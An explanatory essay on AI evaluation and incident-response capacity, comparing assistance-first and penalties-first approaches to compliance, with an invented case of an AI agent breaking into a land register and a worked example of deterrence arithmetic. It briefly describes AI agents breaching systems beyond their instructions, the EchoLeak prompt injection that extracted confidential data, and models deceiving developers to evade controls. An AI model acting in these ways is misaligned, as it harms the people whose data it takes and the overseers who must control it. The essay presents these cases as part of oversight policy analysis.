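# Assistance and Enforcement in Building AI Evaluation and Incident-Response Capacity

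## What evaluation and incident response require, and what counts as assistance

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies release systems whose abilities they only partly know. Governments increasingly expect someone to test these systems and someone to respond when one causes damage. Both tasks require trained staff, software, computing power, money and access to the system, and a public authority also needs legal powers. An organisation has the capacity for a task when it has everything the task requires and can use it reliably. Many regulators and some companies lack this capacity. Wealthier states, international bodies and private experts can help them acquire it, and an overseer can threaten enforcement against those that lack it. People who study regulation disagree about how much assistance can achieve on its own and what the threat of enforcement adds.

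An invented case makes the terms easier to test. A country of ten million people has a small AI regulator. The agency that keeps the land register tells the regulator that an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks through other software with little human supervision, has got into the register's computers. The agent comes from a company on another continent. Such a breach is plausible. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) mention Australian government websites among the systems that OpenAI's agents breached.

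### Testing an AI system

Evaluation means systematically testing what an AI system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The glossary of the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) pairs it with red teaming, in which a team tries to find weaknesses in the system and ways to misuse it. An evaluator might put the land-register agent in a replica of a government network and check whether it breaks into machines that its instructions never mentioned.

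How much such a test reveals depends on the tester's access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it. The level matters because commercial products have filters that refuse dangerous requests, so a tester with access only to the product may measure the filters and miss what the underlying model can do.

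Testers also need documents, such as the results of the developer's own tests, and they need time. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The longest time frame in Charnock and colleagues' scheme is more than twenty working days.

Deep access also creates an opportunity for theft, so testers need a secure setting to work in. Charnock and colleagues borrow safeguards from other industries: accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms on the developer's premises, vetted staff, and file-access logs. If a regulator can offer none of these, the developer has a defensible reason to refuse access.

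A regulator does not always need the deepest access it can get. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors on three tasks, varying the networks' size (a stand-in for computing power), the number of queries they could make and their access to the internals of the system under audit. For estimating how differently a system treats two groups of people, more queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access. For catching a developer who reports a false answer in place of the system's real one, access was decisive. For spotting lies by large language models, the first level of internal access was crucial, but deeper levels were not.

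The first two experiments used small, purpose-built classifiers, so their exact trade-offs can't be assumed to hold for the largest commercial models. An ally can donate computing power but not access to somebody else's model, which only the developer can grant or a law can compel. If the pattern holds at scale, donated resources help most where the developer is honest.

### Incidents, near misses and the response to them

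The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define it as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

- injury to people's health;
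- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI incident counts as serious only if it results in a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda add that each jurisdiction may judge seriousness differently.

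A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not. The OECD classifies it separately, as an "AI hazard", but others draw the boundary differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that the public AI Incident Database accepts near harm, while the European Union's AI Act counts an incident as serious only once harm has occurred. California's law on frontier models covers one kind of event that need not have hurt anyone: a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

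The land register case shows why officials should care about these boundaries. If the agent altered titles, it harmed property. If it copied personal files, the company or its customer may have breached laws that protect fundamental rights. If it only looked around and left, the event was a near miss, and the AI regulator cannot act under a law that covers only realised harm. In all three cases, however, the event is already a cybersecurity incident. The American standards agency's guide by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, uses a statutory definition that covers anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality or integrity of an information system. So the country's cybersecurity agency may have clear powers when its AI regulator has none. *Beyond Predictable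 Paths* (2026), on incident reporting for agents, acknowledges that AI incidents and ordinary security incidents are still hard to tell apart.

Incident response means detecting, containing, reporting, investigating and learning from an incident. Nelson and colleagues write that organisations once finished most responses within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months, and preparation must be continuous. Detection needs people as well as software. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

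Investigating an incident requires records that outsiders rarely see. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds: logs of all the agent's inputs and outputs, documentation of the system (with access to it where necessary), and information about the tools the agent used. Its example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed hidden instructions in an email to extract confidential data. The public notices explain what happened, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a legitimate request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures may need different fixes.

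Companies also keep some such records only briefly, or not at all. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers contracts under which they did not keep them at all.

### Who may do what

A regulator is a public body with legal authority over those who build or use AI. Its powers depend on its statute. For example, the European Union's AI Office can request information from developers and impose sanctions. An AI institute is a government body that tests systems and advises, but usually has no power to compel anyone. The OECD's *AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary from about mid-2024, notes that these institutes depend largely on access that companies grant voluntarily, which may be too shallow for a thorough evaluation. Either body can receive incident reports, depending on how the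 reporting system is designed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines this choice in nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries.

Private evaluators may do what their contracts allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a high standard, in which auditors use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to test a company's systems and practices and verify its safety claims. Practice can fall well short of this. Goyal and colleagues report that in the outside inquiry into the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers had six days to address seven questions fixed in advance.

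Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability; *Frontier AI Auditing* includes systems up to a year behind the best. They have no public authority, but they hold the logs and can shut the models down. The division of labour in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) shows how unevenly the ability to respond to an incident is spread. The model's provider can revoke access, restrict what its agents may do or go back to an earlier safe version. The organisation that runs an AI application can disable it. The target of an attack may need guidance even to identify the attacker.

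### Help, enforcement and the cases in between

Technical assistance is help with doing the work, through training, seconded experts, testing tools, computing power and joint exercises. Legal assistance is help with the rules, such as drafting a law, explaining what a duty means or designing a reporting form. Enforcement is monitoring for breaches and imposing consequences for them. Intervention is any step an overseer takes against an organisation's will, such as a compulsory inspection, a fine, a market restriction or a public listing.

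Enforcement and intervention overlap but are not the same. A regulator that reads the reports a company willingly files is enforcing, because monitoring is part of enforcement, but it has forced nothing on anyone. If it blocks the land-register agent at the border of the national network, it is intervening, even if the company has broken no rule. A workable test for telling help from intervention is whether the recipient can refuse, and what the overseer will do if it does. Three arrangements make this test harder to apply.

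Suppose an inspector visits a firm free of charge, at the firm's request, on condition that the firm corrects any serious faults the inspector finds. The firm is free to decline the visit, but once it accepts, it must make the corrections. The visit is technical assistance with an enforceable condition, and it becomes intervention if the inspector refers an uncorrected fault to colleagues who can fine the firm. If the inspector can do nothing when the firm refuses to correct a fault, the visit is only advice, even if the brochure describes it as more than that.

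A fine that the regulator suspends while the firm follows an improvement plan is still enforcement, because the regulator has already found a breach and set the amount. The plan may include substantial help, such as a trainer or a new testing procedure, and that part is assistance in the ordinary sense. But if the firm improves, an evaluator cannot attribute the improvement to the training alone, because the firm was also trying to avoid the fine.

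The public list of deficient countries is the hardest of the three to classify. The body that publishes it fines nobody and may offer every listed country a team of advisers. But the countries did not agree to be listed, and banks, investors or trading partners may treat them worse as a result. The list is therefore an intervention in which third parties impose most of the penalty. Publication makes it coercive, because the same findings sent confidentially to the government concerned would be assistance.

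### The regulator's first three months

On the first day, the regulator in the land-register case must be able to do the following.

1. Take the call. An officer with authority to act has to be on duty, and the registry has to know the number.
2. Help the registry to shut the agent out without destroying the evidence, which means blocking the account it used, isolating the affected machines and copying their logs.
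3. Reach a person at the company who can stop the agent.
4. Require the company to preserve its records before routine deletion removes them.
5. Agree with the cybersecurity agency, the data-protection authority and the police who leads, and check whether any legal deadline for reporting has started to run.

The first week is mostly about finding out what happened.

6. Obtain the logs themselves, since a company's summary of them leaves out what the company did not think to look for.
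7. Trace the identity behind each of the agent's actions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* explains why: it helps to show whether somebody managed the agent's credentials badly or the agent got round the access controls.
8. Work out whose instructions the agent was following. They could have come from a customer, from the company's own test or from text that an attacker planted on a web page.
9. Establish what the agent read, copied or changed, and warn the people affected, other agencies and foreign counterparts.

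Within three months the regulator has to turn the findings into repairs.

10. Reconstruct the incident on the same version of the model with the same surrounding software. Ezell and colleagues note that this can require grey-box or white-box access.
11. Test whether the company's fix works, at which point incident response has become evaluation.
12. Decide on an order, a penalty or neither, publish the reasons, and check later that the company did what it undertook to do.
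13. Correct its own procedures and rehearse them with the registry.

International documents cover little of this so far. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, and expressly excludes guidance on corrective action.

Outsiders could supply much of the list. An ally can lend computers for rerunning the incident and analysts to read the logs, and a foreign lawyer can draft the preservation order. But someone in the country needs statutory authority to sign that order. If the company is abroad, it can still ignore the order unless the regulator can restrict its business in the country or another government will act on the regulator's behalf.

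There are three positions on how to respond to failures to follow rules. The assistance-first view, which scholars call the management approach, holds that most failures come from inability or unclear rules, so help is the main remedy. The penalties-first view, or enforcement approach, holds that most serious failures are deliberate, so monitoring and sanctions are the main remedy. The escalating approach starts with help and moves to stronger measures if the recipient does not improve.

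They disagree about why organisations fail. The company in the example may have been unable to control its agent, or unwilling to pay for controls. The regulator may lack analysts because nobody trained them, or because its government never wanted a regulator that worked. They also disagree about whether capacity lasts after the helpers leave, and whether companies will tell an adviser about a near miss if the adviser's colleagues can fine them for it. The escalating approach also raises the question of whether a regulator too weak to investigate can make a credible threat.

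## The case for assistance first

The standard argument for helping before punishing comes from two American lawyers who worked on treaties. Abram Chayes had been legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes had been an under secretary of the Air Force. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, asked why governments fall short of international agreements they have signed. They later developed the answer in a book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995). The argument has three premises:

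1. States generally mean to keep the agreements they make.
2. When a state falls short, the usual reason is an unclear rule, a lack of means, or the time that large changes take. Deliberate breach is uncommon.
3. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so governments seldom use them.

Anyone who wants better compliance should therefore put most of their effort into help, clearer rules and openness, and save coercion for flagrant violations.

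### Why states keep most agreements

Chayes and Chayes give three reasons to expect good faith from states. First, officials are short of time, so they follow an existing rule unless somebody shows them that circumstances have changed. An official who proposes an open violation also has to persuade the rest of the ministry. Second, international law binds states only by consent, and years of bargaining usually leave each party to a treaty with something it wants to keep. Third, governments accept that treaties oblige them. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Ministries spend years on the wording of treaties, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected everyone to ignore the text.

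They admit that none of this proves the premise. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and nobody knows how to weigh the invasions against the borders it left alone when measuring compliance. The rival claim, that states keep their word only when it benefits them, is just as hard to test, because an analyst can nearly always find some interest the state was serving. They themselves assume good faith because the assumption is useful to people trying to improve compliance, so a critic can reject it without disputing any facts.

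The assumption fits some AI bodies better than others. A national regulator is a public office with routines and a legal mandate, much like the ministries Chayes and Chayes had in mind. Companies don't consent to statutes as states consent to treaties, so for AI developers the argument has to rest on routine and a sense of legal duty.

### Why they fall short

Unclear rules are the first source of trouble. The 1972 US-Soviet treaty on anti-ballistic missiles required each side to put its early-warning radars "along the periphery" of its territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and whether they were on the periphery was debatable. It then built one at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres inside, which was hard to defend on any reading. Chayes and Chayes judged that every other alleged Soviet violation on the US government's annual lists was open to honest dispute.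 They thought more detailed drafting would not solve the problem, because precise texts create loopholes and only a few experts can follow them.

Lack of means matters most for AI because testing AI systems, like cutting sulphur dioxide emissions, takes legislation, regulations, scientific judgement, officials and money. A state that promises to cut those emissions by 30 per cent has to change what power companies and drivers do, whereas even the poorest state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

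The best evidence comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half the members had fully reported their annual consumption of these chemicals. An expert group investigated the cause instead of assuming it, and found that most of the non-reporters were developing countries that could not comply without technical help. But reporting doesn't threaten any industry, so the finding doesn't show whether the same governments would have cut consumption once they knew how.

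States also need time to change, and one that is still moving toward compliance can look like a violator if it is assessed at a single point. The ozone agreements became stricter in stages. The 1985 convention required little beyond cooperation in research, the 1987 protocol required a 50 per cent cut by 2000, and by 1990 the parties had agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000.

### Why they distrust sanctions

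*Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg 2002), a study of how the European Union gets its members to follow its law, reports the book's view of sanctions: few treaties allow them, governments seldom impose them even where a treaty does, and they probably achieve little when governments try.

Some cases in the article fit poorly with the last part of that verdict. Japan joined a moratorium on whaling only when the United States threatened trade sanctions, after a long period of urging had achieved nothing. American pressure also ended programmes to build nuclear reprocessing plants in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. Chayes and Chayes report these cases themselves, and their position allows for them because they object only to coercion as the normal method.

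The rare use of penalties is also weak evidence that they are ineffective, because a threat that everyone believes never has to be carried out. Penalties may also have been rare because there was little to punish. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, whose reply Tallberg summarises, contend that most treaties ask for only modest changes in behaviour.

### The three remedies

**Capacity building** supplies the missing knowledge, administrative skill or money. The Montreal Protocol was the first treaty whose parties agreed to pay a significant part of developing countries' compliance costs. Supporters of capacity building accept that it has limits. Tallberg notes that outsiders cannot repair every political or economic weakness, and training will not give a government control over provinces that disobey it.

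**Rule interpretation** means that someone with authority, such as a court or an informal mediator, explains what a rule requires. The purpose is to settle the meaning for everyone, so that a state that misread the rule can correct itself and a state that exploited its vagueness can no longer use it as an excuse.

Transparency lets each party see what the others are doing. Tallberg explains that this helps them coordinate on the same standard, reassures them that nobody is taking advantage of them, and shows them how other countries' policies have worked. It also exposes parties that fall behind to pressure.

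The remedies come together in what Chayes and Chayes call jawboning. A state whose conduct looks wrong has to explain itself, and the other parties examine the explanation. If it pleads ignorance, they clarify the rule; if it pleads poverty, they offer help. Eventually it has no excuses left and must either conform or openly defy the rule. The Soviet Union maintained for years that the Krasnoyarsk radar tracked objects in space, then acknowledged the breach and agreed to eliminate it. (Washington had tied the issue to progress on future arms control, so the Soviet Union had more than embarrassment to consider.)

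The most attractive feature of putting assistance first is that it helps show why a body fails. If a regulator has received computers, training and clear guidance and still tests nothing, a lack of means no longer explains the failure.

*The New Sovereignty* argues that talk has force because a state needs to remain a member in good standing of the organisations that manage the world's common affairs. This pressure is gentler than a trade embargo, and it works only on states that belong to such organisations.

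Sometimes it is better to change the rule. From 1954 an international shipping body limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea. It repeatedly tightened the limits, but the results were modest because nobody could check what a captain did in mid-ocean. In 1978 it required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The equipment was expensive, but port authorities could easily see whether a ship had it, and compliance was nearly 100 per cent. By the same logic, a duty to keep an AI agent's logs for six months should be easier to supervise than a duty to manage its risks responsibly. Supporters of penalties can also cite the tanker case, since making violations easy to detect is half of what they propose.

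### The argument applied to AI

The case for assistance first applies to AI because evaluation methods are immature, the rules are new, and few people can do the work. If a regulator has no analysts, cutting its budget will not provide them. A fine may persuade a company to hire a tester, but only if testers are available and the company can tell what the law requires it to test.

In February 2026 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, published *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief by Dias on the countries where these shortages are worst. In the brief, "assurance" means assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result, which includes evaluation, auditing and certification. The brief draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. Because they do assurance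 for a living, they have an interest in more spending on it, but many of the shortages they describe can be checked.

The clearest gap is in funding. India initially allocated about $2 million to AI trust and safety, and Brazil about $7 million. In 2025 the United States' AI safety institute received $82 million, Britain's $65 million, the European Union's $51 million and Canada's $36.5 million.

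Computing power is scarce as well. The United States has 75 per cent of the world's clusters of specialised AI chips, and only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI models. Dias reports that Stanford University's HELM, a large evaluation of 30 models across 42 scenarios, required $38,001 for access to the commercial models and about 19,500 hours of chip time to test the open ones. A donor could cover bills of that size fairly easily.

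Local knowledge is harder to donate. BBQ, a widely used English-language test of social bias, covers race, religion, gender and several other characteristics but omits caste. To adapt it for India, evaluators checked the questions by hand and had people verify that they made sense in context. They then machine-translated the questions into seven languages, had the translations corrected, and devised new measures before they could test a model. A seconded expert using the standard version would have produced a result that looked sound but missed caste discrimination, which is prevalent in India.

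Skilled people also leave for better pay in richer countries, so a training programme may end up training workers for the countries that funded it. Some obstacles are legal. An American statute stops companies from handing personal communications to foreign authorities unless the two countries have a suitable agreement. If the logs in the land-register case contained such communications, the regulator would need legal help with a treaty before engineers could examine them.

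Dias proposes five strategies:

1. Decide what needs assurance, through a national assessment of AI risks.
2. Choose methods that suit the country and the use. Where technical tests are too difficult, start with organisations' procedures and professional expertise.
3. Build capacity: AI literacy among officials and the public, computing infrastructure, professional skills, and funding from home and abroad.
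4. Set criteria through binding rules, non-binding guidance or technical standards.
5. Cooperate with other countries, for example by seconding experts, sharing testing tools and giving access to cloud computing.

Deciding what to test comes before buying the equipment, which is sensible because a country worried about fraud needs different tests from one worried about hate speech. Two of the three older remedies are easy to recognise here: capacity building, which keeps its name, and rule interpretation, much of which is handled through shared criteria. The peer pressure that Chayes and Chayes relied on has less scope, because a country can't lose good standing in a group it never joined. Dias cites a 2024 United Nations survey which found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

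Some of the brief's evidence counts against relying on assistance alone. Dias says regulation is one of the main drivers of assurance, and most developing countries have no AI law that requires it. According to one interviewee, the companies in these countries that do assurance mostly have foreign clients and do it because of laws such as the EU's AI Act. If so, training would produce assessors whom few local firms had a reason to hire. But the EU's law drew threats of tariffs, and Dias doubts that most developing countries could withstand similar pressure. For them, strict duties on foreign developers may not be a realistic alternative to assistance.

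### Whether organisations tell a helper more

Another argument for starting with assistance is that overseers learn about most faults from the organisation that has them, and an organisation has less to fear from an adviser than from a prosecutor. If overseers start with punishment, they will hear about fewer near misses and learn less about how systems fail.

The incentives fit in one line. A company gains by reporting a fault when

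*h + pF > r + c*

where *h* is the value of the help it will receive, *p* the chance that the overseer finds the fault unaided, *F* the loss if that happens, *r* the loss that follows from reporting, and *c* the cost of preparing the report.

Suppose the developer in the land-register case discovers a near miss that nobody else noticed. The fine would be €1 million, the chance of being caught is 2 per cent, and a report costs €10,000 in staff time. Keeping quiet therefore has an expected cost of €20,000. If a prosecutor halves the fine for those who confess, reporting costs €510,000, so the company keeps quiet. The company would report to an adviser who can promise that no penalty will follow, because reporting would then cost only the €10,000 in staff time.

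The arithmetic supports the argument, but the result depends partly on the fine for concealment. Without the fine, silence would cost the company nothing, so it would report only if the help were worth more than €10,000 to it. The help might be worth that much to a small firm or a land registry, but a frontier developer usually knows more about its model than any adviser does and would gain little. The adviser also cannot protect it from lawsuits or bad publicity. The disclosure argument therefore supports protecting those who report, and it is strongest for organisations that need the help.

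The size of the effect is still an empirical question. A fair test would compare reports before and after an overseer separated advice from punishment. It would count serious near misses separately, because a friendly adviser may receive many reports of trivial ones. Fear is also only one reason for not reporting. The countries that failed to report under the Montreal Protocol mostly lacked the ability to do so, and a promise of leniency would not have produced their data.

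### What would count against the position

Chayes and Chayes concede that they assume states generally act in good faith, and no count of treaties kept and broken will refute that assumption. Evidence can, however, contradict the other premises.

The claim about causes would fail if well-funded bodies with clear instructions broke rules about as often as poor and confused ones, or if breaches clustered where compliance was expensive rather than technically difficult. In a passage that Tallberg quotes, the book blames most breaches on a lack of "capability or clarity or priority", but a serious test has to leave out priority, because almost any breach would fit the theory if low priority counted as incapacity. A government that could fund an AI regulator but prefers to spend the money elsewhere has made a choice, and supporters of penalties cite the same behaviour as evidence for their own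 view. Dias describes poor countries that put hunger and ethnic violence ahead of AI assurance, an understandable choice that more training would not necessarily change.

The claim that sanctions are ineffective would be wrong if threats regularly changed behaviour where help and persuasion had not. Japan's decision on whaling is one case where they did. A few more cases would not settle the question, because governments may make threats only when they expect them to work.

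Capacity building would fail as a remedy if the bodies that received it improved no faster than similar bodies that did not, or slipped back after the advisers left. This comparison could be made in aviation, public health and workplace safety, which have longer records of assistance than AI does. It has to measure performance as well as compliance. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the whaling convention fully complied with their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. An AI regulator could likewise file every report that an international body asks for and still be unable to stop an AI agent inside its own land register.

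## The case for penalties first

Supporters of penalties have in mind an organisation that knows the rule and could follow it, but expects to gain more by breaking it. Training and clearer rules don't change that calculation. Tallberg notes that a government may value signing an agreement without caring about its contents, and the same could be true of a company that signs a safety pledge at a summit. On this view, an overseer has to catch cheating often enough, and punish it heavily enough, that organisations no longer gain from it.

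### The deterrence condition

An actor that cares only about money complies when

*C < pF*

where *C* is the cost of complying, *p* the chance that the regulator detects a breach and makes the penalty stick, and *F* the size of the penalty.

Take an invented developer with a finished model, deciding whether to pay for a thorough evaluation before release. Testers, computing power and six weeks of postponed sales would cost it €10 million. A rival is about to release a similar model, and customers worth another €30 million would go to the rival during the delay. Complying therefore costs €40 million. The fine for skipping the evaluation is €100 million, but the regulator has only a 10 per cent chance of imposing it, so the expected penalty is €10 million. The developer skips the evaluation and on average comes out €30 million ahead. To change its mind, the legislature would have to set the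 fine above €400 million, or the regulator would have to raise its chance of success above 40 per cent. (Help that made testing cheaper would work on the other side of the inequality.)

A fuller calculation would include the developer's own losses if the untested model caused an accident. Suppose skipping the tests adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the company €500 million and everyone else €5 billion. The company's expected loss rises by €5 million, which is too little to change its decision. The expected loss to everyone else is €50 million, more than the cost of complying, but the company doesn't pay it. A penalty makes the company take some of that harm into account.

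The 10 per cent combines the chances of success at several steps, so a weakness at any step lowers it. If the regulator examines half of all releases, its analysts recognise a poor evaluation two times in five, and half of its cases survive an appeal, the chances multiply to 10 per cent.

### Why a good compliance record may mean little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept much of the evidence that Chayes and Chayes rely on. States do keep most of their agreements and seldom punish one another for breaches. But governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to break.

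They illustrate the problem with an invented school board that has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. A board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. She has not checked whether the orchestras in her district switched to easier music. Anyone who counts broken treaties can make the same error, because governments that cannot enforce a difficult treaty may sign only easy ones.

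They measure the difficulty of an agreement by its "depth", meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. To show why depth matters, they model two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to equal cuts. Each country gains when the other cuts its tariffs but would prefer to keep its own. If one cheats, the other can suspend the agreement for a time. Suspension for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent cancellation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

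The limit arises because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. After a small cut, each country is still close to the tariff it would choose for itself, so it gains little by returning to it. In the paper's appendix, the gain from cheating is approximated as growing with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples the gain. Deeper agreements therefore need heavier punishments.

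A penalty has to cost the cheater at least what it gained, regardless of how much the other side suffered. A fine on an AI company can therefore be far too small if it is based on the damage done. A company that saved €40 million by skipping an evaluation would owe nothing if it happened to cause no harm.

Downs and colleagues then look at what treaties required. SALT II, a US-Soviet arms agreement, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what both sides already planned. They also challenge the ozone case, which provides the best evidence for the assistance-first view, because most of the cuts in emissions came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. By contrast, trade rules became more demanding, and enforcement grew with them. Under the old world trade agreement, members used formal sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization,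 approves retaliation automatically unless members unanimously reject it.

They expect selection to distort the record of violations less than the record of treaties, so they also examine why states broke the rules. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, a Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. A lack of technical assistance does not explain an excess that large. Rich countries were often the main offenders under the fisheries agreements, although they could have afforded to monitor their fleets. They saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while other countries' boats ignored the limits.

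Even the oil-tanker case, which Chayes and Chayes used to show the value of a better rule, involved a threat. Port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine.

### What Chayes and Chayes could reply

A demanding rule usually takes more skill and money to follow, and there is usually more to gain from breaking it. A government that misses a steep emissions target may have cheated, or it may have been unable to control its power stations. The tariff model can't be used to distinguish these cases, because in it every country can set whatever tariff it likes. So even if deep agreements fail more often without enforcement, incapacity might still explain many of the failures.

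The causal link between depth and enforcement could also be reversed. Countries that already wanted closer trade may have accepted a stricter tribunal because they expected to obey it. Downs and colleagues offer the violations they cite as counterexamples to the claim that enforcement hardly matters, not as typical cases. They admit that some deep agreements have little enforcement. Several arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are examples, although the collapse of the Soviet system may explain why states accepted them. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

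The selection objection seriously weakens any argument based on the share of treaties that states keep. It has less force where someone has investigated why a particular failure happened, as the expert group did with the countries that failed to report under the Montreal Protocol. An AI regulator facing a breach needs evidence of why that breach happened.

### Why frontier developers are the best case for penalties

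Unlike a ministry that cannot afford a statistician, a frontier developer employs specialists, buys computing power on a scale that few governments can match, and knows its own model better than any outsider. If it tests less than the rules require, lack of means is usually a poor explanation, although some useful tests may not exist yet. It can also deny outsiders access to its models. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, some developers did this to the UK's institute.

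Competition makes the problem worse. In the invented example, €30 million of the €40 million cost of complying comes from customers lost to the rival. If the two companies privately agree to test their models, either can still break the agreement, release first and take €30 million of business from the other, while saving the €10 million that testing costs. A company that suspects the other will cheat has the same reason to cheat first. A law that delays both companies removes the head start, so each pays only the €10 million for testing.

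This helps explain why some developers ask governments to regulate them. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* describes OpenAI's support for mandatory safety requirements on frontier companies. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation that include testing, auditing and independent evaluators. TechRadar also suggests a less flattering motive: rich companies can afford independent testing more easily than smaller competitors can.

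A developer may act without the threat of a penalty. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, Amodei said at the end of November 2026 that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. The simple condition leaves out reputation and sincere concern, either of which could explain the decision. But Anthropic set the length of the delay itself, and its decision did not bind its competitors.

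### The British committee's proposals

Britain is a good test of how far cooperation can go, because its AI Security Institute has expertise that most countries lack but no power to compel developers. The House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence on this in October 2026. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that led them to leave, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered them.

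The committee's findings followed on 18 November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the members praise the institute's work and credit voluntary cooperation with making it possible. They also conclude that such cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release or disclosure of incidents. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements:

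1. no definitions of acceptable harm or thresholds for risk;
2. no statutory power to obtain access to models;
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims;
4. too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release;
5. no required evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory incident reporting;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
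8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. weak protection for whistleblowers.

Most of these gaps fit the deterrence condition. Access, verification, incident reports and whistleblowers would raise the chance of detection, while liability and the power to stop a release would make the consequences of a breach more severe. The first gap is different because a company cannot comply with a risk threshold that nobody has set. Chayes and Chayes would call this an unclear rule, which a larger fine would not clarify.

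The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the law would allow the regulator to:

- make developers submit their safety claims to outside checks;
- halt training runs and tests that carry high risks;
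- postpone a release or ban it outright;
- take a service offline while its risks are out of control.

Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the institute would advise them on the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce their decision. At present companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

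The power to prohibit deployment resembles the power to detain tankers. Anybody can see that a company has launched a product without permission, whereas a regulator may struggle to discover that a developer tested badly. If detection were certain, a penalty just above €40 million would be enough to make the hypothetical developer wait. This advantage disappears when a company uses a model only internally, and somebody still has to judge whether the evidence submitted for permission is good enough.

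The Joint Committee on Human Rights also asked for such powers in September 2026. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it complained that British regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block dangerous ones. By then the government had rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off a model in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

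Twelve days after the November report, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave evidence to a different Commons committee. His evidence showed how he then meant to deal with developers, though it was not a formal reply to the report. IBTimes UK lists incident reporting and independent checks among the safeguards he wants other countries to agree on in 2027. For now, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but companies can decline both.

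### Where penalties stop working

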